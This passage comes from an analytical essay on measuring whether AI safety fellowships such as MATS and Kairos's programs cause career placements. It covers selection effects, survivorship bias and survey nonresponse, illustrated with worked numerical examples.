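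The strongest predictor was prior contact with a mentor. Nanda runs his own selection and training process, and 23 of his trainees also went through the regular MATS pipeline. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked 13 of them, or 57%, compared with 19% of everyone in the empirical track's third stage. Fourteen of the 23 had failed the second stage, but streams still ranked 8 of them. Streams ranked none of the 892 other people who failed the second stage and got no special treatment.

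This doesn't mean that knowing a mentor got them in. Nanda had chosen these people through his own process, and probably knew more about their research than an application form could show. But their earlier work with him matters for evaluation, because a trainee who has already worked with a leading researcher has begun entering the field before the fellowship starts. If the trainee later gets a job, anyone judging MATS by its placement rate will credit the program with the whole path.

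### Would they have come without the stipend?

Another way to gauge prior commitment is to ask alumni whether they would have taken part without pay. MATS has some reason to think it paid more than people needed. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for its winter 2023–24 program because of alumni feedback.

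Suppose 30% of a program's alumni say they would have taken part unpaid. That figure is neither the baseline rate nor a lower bound on it, because the question assumes that the program exists and offers them a place. A person might be willing to give up a summer's income to work with a good mentor and still be unable to enter the field alone, because they would have no chance of finding a mentor, a project or an employer.

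The other 70% could also include people with high baselines. Somebody with rent to pay and a job offer from an AI safety organization would refuse an unpaid fellowship and enter the field anyway. Fellows' answers depend heavily on savings and family circumstances, and alumni who enjoyed the program may overstate what they would have sacrificed for it. A program can still use the answers to estimate how many fellows it might have attracted with less money, which is useful for setting stipends.

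### Credentials

MATS summarizes each application to its empirical track in a composite score from 0 to 4, which mostly decides who reaches the mentors:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution component is 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS then adjusts the research component for relevance, counting experience in full if it directly matches the streams someone applies to, at 85% if it is adjacent and at 60% if it is distant.

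Because of the adjustment, scores for credentials also reward prior engagement with the field. Suppose two applicants each earn 3 out of 4 for research skills, one in AI safety and one in an unrelated science. The first keeps the 3 and the second drops to 1.8, so their composite scores differ by 0.6 even if they are otherwise identical. That is more than the average gap between returning applicants and first-timers, which was 0.42. A program could therefore remove every question about motivation from its application form and still favor people who had already started working in the field.

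It also complicates one of MATS's findings. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tested whether adding the commitment measures to the composite improved predictions of who got ranked in the third stage. Agreement raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.705, and years of engagement raised it from 0.662 to 0.676, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. The count of engagement did not raise it at all. These results don't show that mentors cared about credentials and not commitment, because the composite already contains some of the commitment.

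MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite predicted a ranking with an AUC of 0.823 among everyone who chose the empirical track and 0.678 among those who reached its third stage. The 0.823 figure is partly circular, since most people with low scores never reached the mentors who did the ranking. The 0.678 figure is a fairer test of mentors' own preferences, but the 0.823 figure describes the admissions process as a whole, which is what matters for the baseline.

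Research counted even more with mentors than MATS had planned. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calculated the weights that would best have predicted which of 480 third-stage applicants mentors ranked. Research skills got 57% of the total weight, mathematics 23%, and machine learning engineering none. It is clear enough that research experience matters, but the exact percentages don't mean much, because only 65 applicants were ranked and the new weights predicted little better than the old ones.

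The same tables also show who made up the ranked group, which helps us judge how much each kind of selection could raise the baseline rate. The last column below assumes, purely for illustration, that members of each group have a 60% chance of entering the field without MATS and that everyone else has a 20% chance.

| Group | Share of applicants | Share of those ranked | Rise in baseline from selection |
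|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth for agreement | 19% | 34% | 6 points |
| Has an AI safety referee | 11% | 26% | 6 points |
| Applied before | 26% | 46% | 8 points |
| Top fifth by composite (empirical track) | 20% | 66% | 18 points |

On these assumptions, selection on credentials matters more than selection on any single sign of commitment. The rises can't be added together, because the groups overlap. The results also depend heavily on the assumed 40-point difference. If a high composite made someone only 10 points more likely to enter the field, selecting on it would raise the baseline by less than 5 points. A higher baseline also doesn't always mean a smaller program effect. In the log-odds model from the previous section, people with a 60% chance and people with a 20% chance both gain about 20 points, so selecting on the composite would raise the placement rate by 18 points without changing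 the program effect.

### The coding test

Applicants to three earlier MATS cohorts, numbered 7 to 9, took the same timed coding test from CodeSignal, which sells such tests to employers. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared the scores with admission decisions and with mentors' later ratings of the admitted fellows. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* examined how much of the variation in ratings all the application features together explained, including education, experience and, in cohorts 8 and 9, reviewers' scores.

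| Cohort | Coding test: AUC for admission | Coding test: correlation with mentors' ratings | Variance in ratings explained by all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

The test predicted admission fairly well, which is unsurprising because reviewers could see the scores when they made their decisions. It did not predict ratings at all, so the analysis recommended that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. MATS tells applicants that its second-stage assessments measure "the skills most predictive of success" in certain tracks, but the ratings don't support that claim for this test.

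The ratings are imprecise. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, but the four scores mostly moved together, as if each mentor had one overall opinion of each fellow. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports an average rating between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in every cohort, and most fellows scored close to the average. Each correlation in the table is based on 57 to 71 people, so its margin of error is about ±0.25.

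Even the figures for variance explained are probably too high. The analysis fitted its model to 55 to 67 fellows per cohort and measured the fit on those same fellows. With about five features in cohort 7 and nine in the other two, as the description suggests, random numbers would explain roughly 9%, 14% and 17% of the variance. Cohort 7's 8% is no better than that. (MATS's summary says that features explained less than 25% in every cohort, which its own table contradicts twice.)

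Having a referee from an AI safety organization predicted mentors' ratings little better than the coding test did. In cohort 9, mentors gave fellows with such a referee an average rating of 7.65 and the others 7.31, according to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*. Adding this information to the reviewers' scores did not improve the prediction at all.

### Ratings inside the program and jobs outside it

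These results don't show that MATS avoids cream-skimming. Application features could fail to predict who does well in the fellowship and still predict who would have entered the field without it.

Only fellows have ratings, and all fellows have passed the same filters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have a top coding score, and each of them has a 70% chance of entering the field without help, compared with 20% for each of the others. If the program admits only top scorers, the score can't predict ratings within the cohort, because every fellow has the same score. Yet selecting on it has raised the average chance of entering the field without help from 25% among applicants to 70% among fellows. MATS used more than one criterion, so its fellows' scores varied, but less than the whole pool's. The same problem affects another of MATS's checks, in which the composite failed to predict results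 on an outside work test designed by Anthropic. All 87 people who took that test had already passed several filters, as MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* points out.

Selection can even reverse the relationship between two traits. To get in, an applicant with a poor coding score had to impress reviewers more in other ways than a brilliant coder did. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks for mission alignment, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. This could be because MATS required more commitment from weaker programmers, rather than because good programmers care less about AI safety.

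Employers also judge candidates on different information than mentors do. A mentor rates three months of work on one project, and the rating may depend on whether the project was any good and whether the mentor and fellow got along. An employer deciding whether to interview someone who never attended a fellowship sees a CV, publications, references and perhaps a coding test much like the one MATS used. A credential could therefore help its holder get a job even if it didn't predict research quality.

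MATS also has data on one later outcome, publication, which is closer to a career outcome. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that application features predicted, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, whether fellows in four cohorts went on to publish. In the two cohorts where reviewers had scored applicants' earlier publications, that score was the best single predictor, as people who had published before tended to publish again. The samples ranged from 21 to 87 fellows and the model was again tested on the people it was fitted to, so the true figures are likely lower. Still, credentials may predict what people do after a program better than they predict how mentors rate them during it.

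Research on other programs gives some reason for caution. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied MD-PhD programs, which train doctors to do research, and found that applicants' credentials predicted neither how they did as students nor where they ended up after graduating, even when comparing the top and bottom fifths. But everyone in that study had been admitted, so, like the MATS data, it doesn't show what happened to rejected applicants. To settle the question for AI safety, we would need to know what share of high-scoring and low-scoring applicants entered the field after a rejection. MATS's 2025 alumni survey can't provide this because it covered only alumni.

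### A test from college admissions

Economists faced the same problem with selective colleges. Earlier studies found that graduates earn 3 to 7% more for every 100 points in their college's average score on the SAT, the US admissions test. But selective colleges choose students partly for qualities that employers also pay for, and researchers can observe only some of these. They have data on grades and test scores, but not on the ambition that an admissions officer noticed in an essay or interview.

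Dale and Krueger (2002), in *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College*, used admissions decisions to recover some of the missing information. Suppose one college admits everybody it rates above 60, another admits everybody it rates above 70, and both judge applicants in much the same way. A student accepted by the first and rejected by the second must be rated between 60 and 70. The colleges' ratings already take the application essay into account, so the researcher doesn't need to have read it. With enough colleges at different levels, students who received the same set of acceptances and rejections should be similar on what the committees saw, including information missing from the dataset.

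Dale and Krueger compared students who had matching sets of admission decisions but attended different colleges. In their example, two students get into the University of Pennsylvania and the less selective Pennsylvania State University, and one goes to each. They also tried a simpler version, which adjusts for the number of colleges a student applied to and those colleges' average SAT score, on the theory that people reveal their ability and ambition by where they apply.

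After matching, students who had attended more selective colleges earned about the same as those who had attended less selective ones, so most of the apparent benefit had come from who got in. *Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career* (Dale and Krueger, 2011) repeated the analysis with government earnings records, tracking students who entered college in 1976 until 2007 and adding a group who entered in 1989. Selective colleges again appeared to raise earnings substantially under ordinary controls for grades and test scores, but the estimates fell sharply and were generally indistinguishable from zero after adjusting for where students had applied.

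Both studies found exceptions. In the first, students from low-income families earned more if they went to a selective college, and colleges with higher net tuition had a substantial payoff for students in general. In the second, the payoff remained large for Black and Hispanic students and for students whose parents had less education. A plausible reason is that these students had fewer contacts and less guidance from other sources, but the estimates alone don't show why.

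Bet On It's *Hoxby vs. Dale-Krueger on the Selectivity Premium* discusses the economist Caroline Hoxby's harsh assessment of the method. An obvious weakness is that the comparison depends on students who turned down a more selective college, and they may have had unusual reasons. Perhaps they got a scholarship for exceptional promise, or knew that the less selective college suited their plans better. Dale and Krueger acknowledge both possibilities, and add that if students choose the college that is best for them, the result needn't apply to the average student.

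An AI safety program's apparent benefit could likewise survive adjustment for measured credentials, such as grades and test scores, and still come almost entirely from who got in. The comparison doesn't show that fellowships have no effect, though. Every student in it went to some college, so it is more relevant to choosing MATS over another fellowship than to choosing MATS over no fellowship. Earnings are also a different outcome from entering a small field where many people have no contacts.

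The matched design would be hard to copy with one program's data. Only 18 of the 126 people with MATS offers were missing from the list of those who accepted, and many of them may have declined because they had something better. The simpler version seems more practical, because people who apply to one fellowship can often apply to several. For example, yeedrag got no offer from MATS but got into SPAR, another program that pairs people with research mentors. If programs recorded where else people applied and what happened, and pooled those records, an evaluator could compare people with similar applications who ended up in different places.

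### What to record at application

A program can collect most of what these tests need with a few extra questions. Applicants will shade their answers if they think the answers affect their chances, so the people making admissions decisions should not see the replies about plans and alternatives until they have finished. For every applicant, including those it rejects, a program should record:

- whether they already work in AI safety, paid or unpaid, and for how many hours a week
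- what they have done towards entering the field, with dates, so that a weekend course doesn't count the same as a year of research
- what they expect to be doing in 12 months if they don't get a place
- which other programs and jobs they have applied for, with the results added later
- whether they applied before, to which cohort, and how far they got
- any existing connection to a mentor or to an organization in the field
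- every score and ranking they received, the cutoff at each stage, and the reason for any exception
- permission to contact them in later years, and an address that will still work if they change jobs

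## Counting everyone who was admitted, not only the visible successes

A program that keeps those records has a full list of the people it admitted, and its placement rate should cover all of them. Programs tend to count only the people they can still find. Counting only people who stayed visible, finished or succeeded is called survivorship bias. It usually makes a program look more successful than it was, because people with good jobs in the field are easier to find, and more willing to be contacted, than people who left the field.

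### How people drop out of the count

Figures for "alumni" or "graduates" exclude people who leave before the end. When MATS recruited for its ninth cohort, it said that 80% of alumni "who graduated before 2025" were working on AI safety or security. A fellow who left in week five probably isn't in that figure. Optional later stages narrow the group further. In the same announcement, MATS reported that 75 of the 98 researchers in its latest program were continuing into the extension. A placement rate for extension fellows, like the 61% in *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, leaves out everyone who stopped after the main phase. But some people leave early because they have found a job, and excluding them makes the program look worse.

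Programs also lose contact with people. University email addresses expire, and former fellows change jobs and countries. If a program removes these people from its calculation, it is assuming that they have done as well as everyone else. (Alumni who receive a survey and ignore it cause a similar error, with remedies of its own.)

An evaluator who searches the web for former fellows will miss people with no public profile. A former fellow who now works in advertising may have deleted a three-month AI safety fellowship from her LinkedIn page because it means nothing to her employer. But someone doing sensitive work for a government may have no page, so the search can either overstate or understate the program's success.

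Finally, some people take a job in the field and later leave. They count if the program reports the share of participants who have *ever* worked in AI safety, but not if it reports the share who work there *now*. For a fixed cohort, the first number can't fall, but the second can. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows take AI safety jobs straight after a program, and a tenth of those remaining leave the field each year. Three years later, the program can still report 80% on the first measure, but only 58% on the second.

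LASR's claim that 90% of alumni "have gone on to work" in the field can include people who have since left, while the MATS claim that 80% "are working" in it covers only those still there, so the two figures can't be used to rank the programs. Either measure is legitimate, although a funder who wants more people in the field will care more about the second. A program's baseline rate has to use the same measure as its alumni figure.

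### Starting from the successes

A worse error is to start with people known to have succeeded and trace their paths backward. In the discussion under *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Kidd wondered whether MATS could build a database of everyone working in AI safety and record how they got there, to learn whether MATS had made the difference.

Such a database couldn't settle that question alone, though it would be useful for other things. Suppose it listed 1,000 people working in the field, 300 of whom had attended a certain fellowship. Those 300 would be 80% of the people the fellowship had trained if it had trained 375, but only 10% if it had trained 3,000. The database would look the same in both cases, because it would omit the 75 or 2,700 who weren't in the field. It would also omit everyone who tried to enter the field without a fellowship and failed, so it couldn't show how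 much harder that route was.

Testimonials from founders have the same weakness. Kidd quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who said that the AI safety organization Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Hobbhahn knows his own plans better than any evaluator does, and if he is right, this case may matter more than many ordinary placements. His account is good evidence that a fellowship can lead to a new organization, but it doesn't show how often that happens or how many alumni would have founded something anyway.

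Kidd also quoted Jesse Hoogland, who said that something like the research agenda at his organization, Timaeus, would probably have existed anyway, but "we probably accelerated it by more than a year". The "we" appears to mean Hoogland and his colleagues. If so, he was describing Timaeus's effect on the research, and the quotation is only indirectly relevant to MATS.

MATS also reports that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 co-founded "active" AI safety or security start-ups. This is more informative than two quotations because it has a denominator. But counting only "active" start-ups leaves out those that closed, and the alumni who spent a year or two on them when they could have taken other jobs. It would be fairer to list every founder among the people admitted, ask each of them the same question and publish all the answers.

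*Alumni outcomes*, published by the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, collects testimonials from twelve fellows across 2022 to 2025 but doesn't show how the other fellows fared. ERA set a good example in an older post about former fellows' careers by stating that the post was not intended to prove the program's impact.

### The 80 people Kairos found

Kairos is a nonprofit that runs SPAR, supports university AI safety groups and holds workshops. In announcing $50 million from Coefficient Giving, Kairos (2026) wrote that a "shallow retrospective" had identified around 80 people who got full-time roles in core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs. Thomas-Walters misreads this as a retrospective that looked at around 80 people, which would make it a very small study. Kairos found around 80 successes, and the number of people it examined to find them would be larger.

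Kairos explains in a footnote that it had an AI agent search all its historical program data for people who now hold full-time AI safety roles. Staff then checked each match by hand, confirming the job and deciding whether the employer was a "mission-aligned organization in AI safety or policy", which Kairos calls a relatively high bar. Kairos therefore started from its participants and worked forward, which is the right direction. Its strict definition presumably excludes independent researchers, most doctoral students, and anyone who has since left the field.

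The hand check could remove people the agent had wrongly counted but couldn't add people the agent had missed. This supports Kairos's description of its estimate as conservative, at least as a count of people in such jobs.

Kairos didn't report the number of participants, which would have been the easiest figure to provide. Its recruitment posts give a rough idea. In 2026, Kairos said it had trained more than 1,000 people in just under two years, and an earlier post gave over 600 for its first year. If the total was 1,000, the placement rate is 8%. But SPAR was already on its fifth round when Kairos took it over, so the historical data may include people from before Kairos existed. If they bring the total to 1,500, the rate would be about 5%.

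Such a rate would not be a sign of failure. Many participants are university students, and SPAR has grown fivefold under Kairos, so a large share of its participants finished recently. A pooled rate would therefore mostly reflect people who have had little time to find a job. For a meaningful figure, Kairos would have to report each round separately, at the same interval after it began.

Kairos also claims that it was the "primary mediator" of a very large fraction of the 80 people's journeys into the field. Part of its evidence is that many of them had dealt only with Kairos's programs. That sounds persuasive until one asks about the people who didn't get jobs. Here is an invented breakdown of 1,000 participants:

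| Programs attended | Got a job | Did not | Share with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Kairos's | 48 | 828 | 5% |
| Kairos's and others | 32 | 92 | 26% |

In this example, 60% of the successes had attended only Kairos's programs, but people who had also attended other programs were about five times as likely to get a job as those who hadn't. Nobody could discover this by studying only the 80 successes. Kairos cites other evidence, including surveys before and after its programs, but its announcement includes no results from them.

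Survivorship could distort another figure in the announcement. Kairos now thinks its most promising participants take about 5 to 9 months to start having an impact, down from an earlier estimate of 1 to 3 years. It attributes most of the change to a greater sense of urgency, which may be correct. But it doesn't explain how it calculated the time, and one natural method, averaging over the participants who have already moved into the field, gives answers that are too short. Suppose half of a cohort will move after 6 months and the other half after 24. A year after the program, this method would give an average of 6 months, when the true average is 15.

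### Clay's dataset

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* (2026) describes a dataset of 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA, Talos and the governance fellowship GovAI. Clay chose fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. The profiles include current participants as well as alumni.

In a post published on January 2, 2026, Clay asked how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters misdates the post to January 2024 and writes that, as far as she can tell, nobody has taken up the question. It had gone unanswered for months when Thomas-Walters wrote, rather than the more than two years her date implies.

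The dataset includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, who Clay estimates make up between a third and a half of all alumni. He found 218 profiles for MATS, which is 49% of the program total of 446 given in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with Kidd. A commenter on Clay's post suggested that some of the missing alumni may have left for fields outside AI, where the MATS name means less, and that others may be senior enough in AI safety to have removed MATS from their profiles to avoid unwanted messages. The commenter expected the first reason to be more common.

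Clay's preliminary finding is that about 80% of fellowship alumni still work in AI safety. He calls the figure directional because he produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of what counted. Even if every judgment was correct, the figure would cover only the alumni he found. If he found half of all alumni, 40% are known to work in AI safety, 10% are known not to, and the other 50% are unaccounted for. If he found a third, the share known to work in AI safety falls to 27%.

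Clay was encouraged that his 80% matched the rate MATS reports for itself. But MATS, like Clay, probably knows more about alumni who stayed in the field than about those who left, so both figures could be too high for the same reason.

The dataset is better suited to Clay's main question, which was how many people do more than one fellowship.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another after | Did another before or after |
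|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% | 21.5% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% | 32.3% |

The figures of about 30% for ERA and Talos cover people who did another fellowship at any time, including beforehand. About 20% at each program went on to another one afterward.

The overall share of fellows who do a second fellowship, 11.1%, is probably too low, because the denominator includes current participants, who have had no chance to do another one yet. Clay also notes that people are less likely to list the less competitive programs on LinkedIn, which would lower the "before" column most. He didn't think it very efficient for over a tenth of fellows to do a second fellowship. A commenter compared them to students who do several internships before graduating, which seems at least as plausible as Clay's view.

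### One person, several successes

Some people attend more than one program, which complicates adding up results across programs. Clay found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and 7 between MATS and ARENA, a technical training course. If someone attends SPAR, then MATS, and then gets a job at an AI safety organization, both programs correctly count her as a success, but adding their totals counts her twice.

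Suppose two programs have 50 participants each, and 10 people attended both. Each program places 30 people, including all 10 who attended both. Adding the two programs' figures gives 60 people placed out of 100, but counting each person once gives 50 out of 90.

The rows for the nine fellowships in Clay's table add up to 665 profiles, 18 more than his total, probably because some people appear under two fellowships. Others seem to appear under only one of the fellowships they attended. He counts 9 direct moves between GovAI and IAPS, another governance fellowship, but lists only 4 IAPS participants who had done any other fellowship. The percentages for small programs may therefore be quite inaccurate.

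A single program can also count people twice. The commenter who made the comparison with internships also reported that, on average, 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, so adding up the cohort sizes would overstate the number of people trained.

Removing duplicate names fixes these totals, but program effects can overlap even when every program has measured its own effect correctly. Suppose someone needed a $5,000 course to get into a $40,000 fellowship, and needed the fellowship to get hired in the field. The course would be correctly credited with adding one person for $5,000, and the fellowship with adding one for $40,000, but a funder who paid for both spent $45,000 to add one person. There is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit, so an evaluation of the whole field should count her once, against the combined cost of both programs.

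The problem gets worse if programs count a place in another program as a successful outcome. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* includes working on a project at AI Safety Camp among its representative descriptions of what alumni were doing. That is real research, and perhaps a sensible next step. But if taking part in another talent program counts as working in AI safety, two programs could each report a 100% placement rate by sending all their alumni to each other.

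### How to count a cohort

On the day the program fills its places, staff should save the list of everyone who has accepted and never remove a name from it, even if the person leaves after a week. They should also save the names of people who declined, but report them separately. The list should record who already works in AI safety. The organizers of the early Cambridge course worked this out afterward from application forms, and estimated that 18 of the 342 people they had accepted were already working in the field. Counting those 18 as placements would credit the course with jobs they had before it began.

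Next, the program should choose one census date and one definition of AI safety work before anyone looks at outcomes. Thomas-Walters suggests counting people who work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and one of her readers recommended publishing the definition with a timestamp. The definition has to settle whether doctoral students and fellows on a stipend count, and which jobs at AI companies do. Clay estimated that about 30 people in his dataset, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, so including them would noticeably change the result.

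Someone then has to look for everyone on the list. Staff already know where the successful alumni are, and they will be tempted to search harder for a promising fellow who has lost touch than for one who struggled. Everyone should get the same search: public profiles, staff pages and publications first, then an email, then questions to people who knew them. It would help if whoever decides who counts as a success had no stake in the result. As Thomas-Walters points out, much of this information is public. An AI agent can make the first pass, as it did for Kairos, but someone should check a random sample of the people it did not flag to estimate how many successes it misses.

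A shared database would make the search easier and expose duplicates. Kairos is piloting one called Talent Commons, which will hold information on program participants and job applicants. Kairos hopes it could also track the impact of programs. People will be able to see their own records and opt out. Anyone who opts out should still be on the program's original list, with their outcome marked as unknown.

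Published results need a separate category for people whose outcomes are unknown. Programs usually leave these people out, which tends to raise the placement rate, while counting them as failures tends to lower it. Either way, readers can't see how many outcomes are unknown. In its analysis of a 2025 alumni survey, for example, MATS (2026) counted blank answers as negative, so an alumnus who skipped the question about funding appears as someone who received none.

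The invented fellowship from earlier admitted 100 people. Of the 92 who finished, 46 answered its survey, and 39 of those worked in AI safety. It did not survey the 8 who left early. When it later looked them up, it found that one had left in the sixth week for a job at an AI safety organization and still worked there. The other 7 worked in other fields.

| Status at the census date | Left early | Finished | Everyone admitted |
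|---|---|---|---|
| Works in AI safety | 1 | 39 | 40 |
| Does not | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Unknown | 0 | 46 | 46 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

A count over the 92 finishers would have left out the 8 early leavers, one of whom works in AI safety. Of all 100 people admitted, the fellowship knows that 40 work in AI safety and 14 don't. Dividing 40 by the 54 people with known outcomes gives 74% rather than 85%, but those 54 don't represent the cohort either, because they include all of the early leavers and only half of the finishers. Until the fellowship learns more about the other 46, it can only be certain that its placement rate is between 40% and 86%.

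## Correcting for alumni who do not answer

The invented fellowship has 46 alumni with unknown outcomes, all of whom finished the program and then ignored its survey. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in outcome from people who don't. For a placement rate,

bias = share who did not answer × (rate among those who answered − rate among those who did not)

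Suppose half of a program's alumni answer a survey, and 80% of those who answer work in AI safety, compared with 60% of those who don't. The true rate is 70%, so the survey overstates it by 10 points, half of the 20-point difference between the two groups.

A program that has run a survey knows everything in the formula except the placement rate among nonrespondents. That rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the true placement rate must lie between a lower limit that counts every nonrespondent as not placed and an upper limit that counts every nonrespondent as placed. Whatever the respondents said, the limits differ by the share who did not answer. If 54% did not answer, the limits are 54 percentage points apart.

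Few people have a good sense of how alumni who never wrote back are doing. It can be easier to guess how much more willing the successful ones were to reply, and the same arithmetic can start from there:

odds of placement among respondents = true odds × (response rate of placed alumni / response rate of the others)

If 80% of respondents are placed, their odds of placement are 4 to 1. If placed alumni were twice as likely as the others to answer, the true odds are 2 to 1 and the true placement rate is 67%. This calculation doesn't use the overall response rate, but a high one limits how much the two groups' response rates can differ. In this example, the overall response rate could be at most 83%, which would require every placed alumnus and half of the others to answer. A program with a 90% response rate could therefore rule out a twofold difference.

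### Who answers

Alumni who work at AI safety organizations may be more likely to answer a survey because they have good news to report. Those who went back to their old careers may think the survey isn't meant for them, or may not want to tell the people who invested in them that the program didn't lead to a job in AI safety.

Alumni who enjoyed the fellowship may answer a survey out of gratitude, whether or not they found a job. They may also answer generously, so questions about how useful the program was can be biased both by who responds and by what they say. A question about their current employer leaves less room for generosity.

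The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) explains why estimates of volunteering in the United States varied greatly between surveys and did not decline over time, even though other measures of community involvement did. Volunteers are more likely to answer surveys, so as response rates fell, they made up a growing share of respondents. Alumni surveys may have a similar bias, because filling in a form for a fellowship that ended two years ago is also a small act of volunteering.

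People who are doing badly also tend to respond to surveys less often. A Belgian health survey with a response rate of 61.4% produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than that of the census, which had a response rate of 96.5%.

Missing responses could also make some programs look less successful than they are. People in demanding jobs ignore surveys, while alumni looking for work have a reason to answer, because they want to stay on good terms with a program that might recommend them. Overstatement seems more likely, but a program can't assume it without checking.

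### What a response rate can and can't tell you

To measure nonresponse bias, researchers need information about the people who did not answer. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) brought together 59 studies that had obtained it. Some matched the sample to administrative records, while others used answers from an earlier screening interview or went back to people who had not responded the first time. According to the National Research Council, the analysis found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias.

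Nonresponse bias is the share of people who don't answer multiplied by the difference between them and those who do. That difference varies from survey to survey, so a survey with a higher response rate can have more bias. If only 30% of people answer but they differ from the rest by 5 points, the bias is 3.5 points. If 80% answer but differ from the rest by 40 points, the bias is 8 points. Bias also varies between questions in the same survey, since alumni who answer might be typical in age but have very unusual careers.

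The Pew Research Center, a polling organization, found that a low response rate can be harmless. It ran its usual five-day survey, which had a 25% response rate, and a longer, more thorough one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points in the other seven. This suggests that the people reached only through extra effort resemble those who answer readily, but it is weaker evidence about the half who did not answer even the more thorough survey.

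A talent program shouldn't take much comfort from it. In a general poll, people's reasons for answering often have little to do with the questions. An alumni survey asks about careers, and how someone's career is going is one of the main reasons they might reply or not.

Chasing more replies does not necessarily help either. Suppose that 50 of 100 alumni are placed, and that 20 placed alumni and 20 others answer the first email. The survey correctly gives a placement rate of 50%. Staff then message the alumni they know best, and another 15 reply, all of them placed. The response rate rises from 40% to 55%, but the survey now gives a placement rate of 64%. The Council warns that extraordinary efforts to get responses may increase the bias on some estimates.

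A low response rate makes a large bias possible but doesn't prove that there is one. US government agencies that sponsor surveys have to analyze nonresponse bias if they expect fewer than 80% of people to respond, or fewer than 70% to answer a particular question. By that standard, every AI safety program that has published a response rate like MATS's would have to do this analysis.

### The 2024 MATS survey

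MATS's 2024 alumni survey had 72 respondents, or 46% of alumni, which implies that there were about 157 alumni and that 85 of them did not answer. The share of respondents doing alignment work was 78%, or about 56 people. (MATS reported another 78% from the same survey, for respondents who said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. That figure has nothing to do with placement.)

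The table shows what the 78% would mean for all alumni under different assumptions about the people who did not answer.

| Share of nonrespondents doing alignment work | Share of all alumni | Error in the 78% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 12 points too low |
| 78% | 78% | none |
| 60% | 68% | 10 points too high |
| 40% | 57% | 21 points too high |
| 20% | 47% | 31 points too high |
| 0% | 36% | 42 points too high |

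If we assume nothing about the nonrespondents, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 90%. Leaving out independent researchers lowers the 78% to 49% and the range to about 23% to 77%.

The ends of the first range are hard to believe. The true share could be 36% only if every alumnus doing alignment work answered and just 16% of the others did. It could be 90% only if everyone not doing alignment work answered and just 40% of those doing it did. If alumni doing alignment work were twice as likely to answer as the rest, the true share was 64%, and if they were three times as likely, it was 54%. Between 54% and 78% seems a sensible guess, but it depends on an assumption about who answers surveys that the data can't confirm.

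The survey shows that at least 36% of MATS alumni were doing alignment work, which would be a high placement rate for an introductory course. But it can't show whether MATS placed more of its alumni than another program that reports 60% or 90%.

### The 2025 MATS survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. MATS cautions that the survey was opt-in and its respondents were "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni". The analysis doesn't include a response rate. If the survey went to all 446 people whom Kidd gave as the program total in his podcast interview, about 28% answered, but the group surveyed may not match that total exactly.

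The main table covers the 106 respondents from the fourth cohort onward and splits them into nine groups of 4 to 20 people. (The labels ending in .1 seem to refer to extension phases.)

| Cohort | Respondents | Published since MATS | Received funding | At an AI safety organization | At a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 70% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 5.0 | 6 | 100% | 83% | 83% | 50% |
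| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 64% | 45% | 100% | 91% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 83% | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| 7.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 100% | 80% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 75% | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| 8.0 | 15 | 40% | 20% | 100% | 87% |
| 8.1 | 18 | 33% | 22% | 94% | 100% |

Groups this small can't support a comparison between cohorts. The 100% figures for cohort 5.1 come from four people, and if one of them had answered differently, the figure would be 75%. Even if MATS had picked those four at random, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true rate as low as 40%. The lower publication rates in cohort 8 don't show that it did worse, because it ran in the summer of 2025 and its members had only just finished, or had not yet finished, when MATS surveyed them.

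The two employment columns have a more serious problem. The percentages work out to 101 of the 106 respondents at an AI safety organization and 86 at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI systems), so at least 81 must have been at both. It isn't credible that four-fifths of respondents worked at frontier labs, including all 18 people in cohort 8.1, even though people on a lab's safety team might reasonably count in both columns. An error in processing the answers seems more likely.

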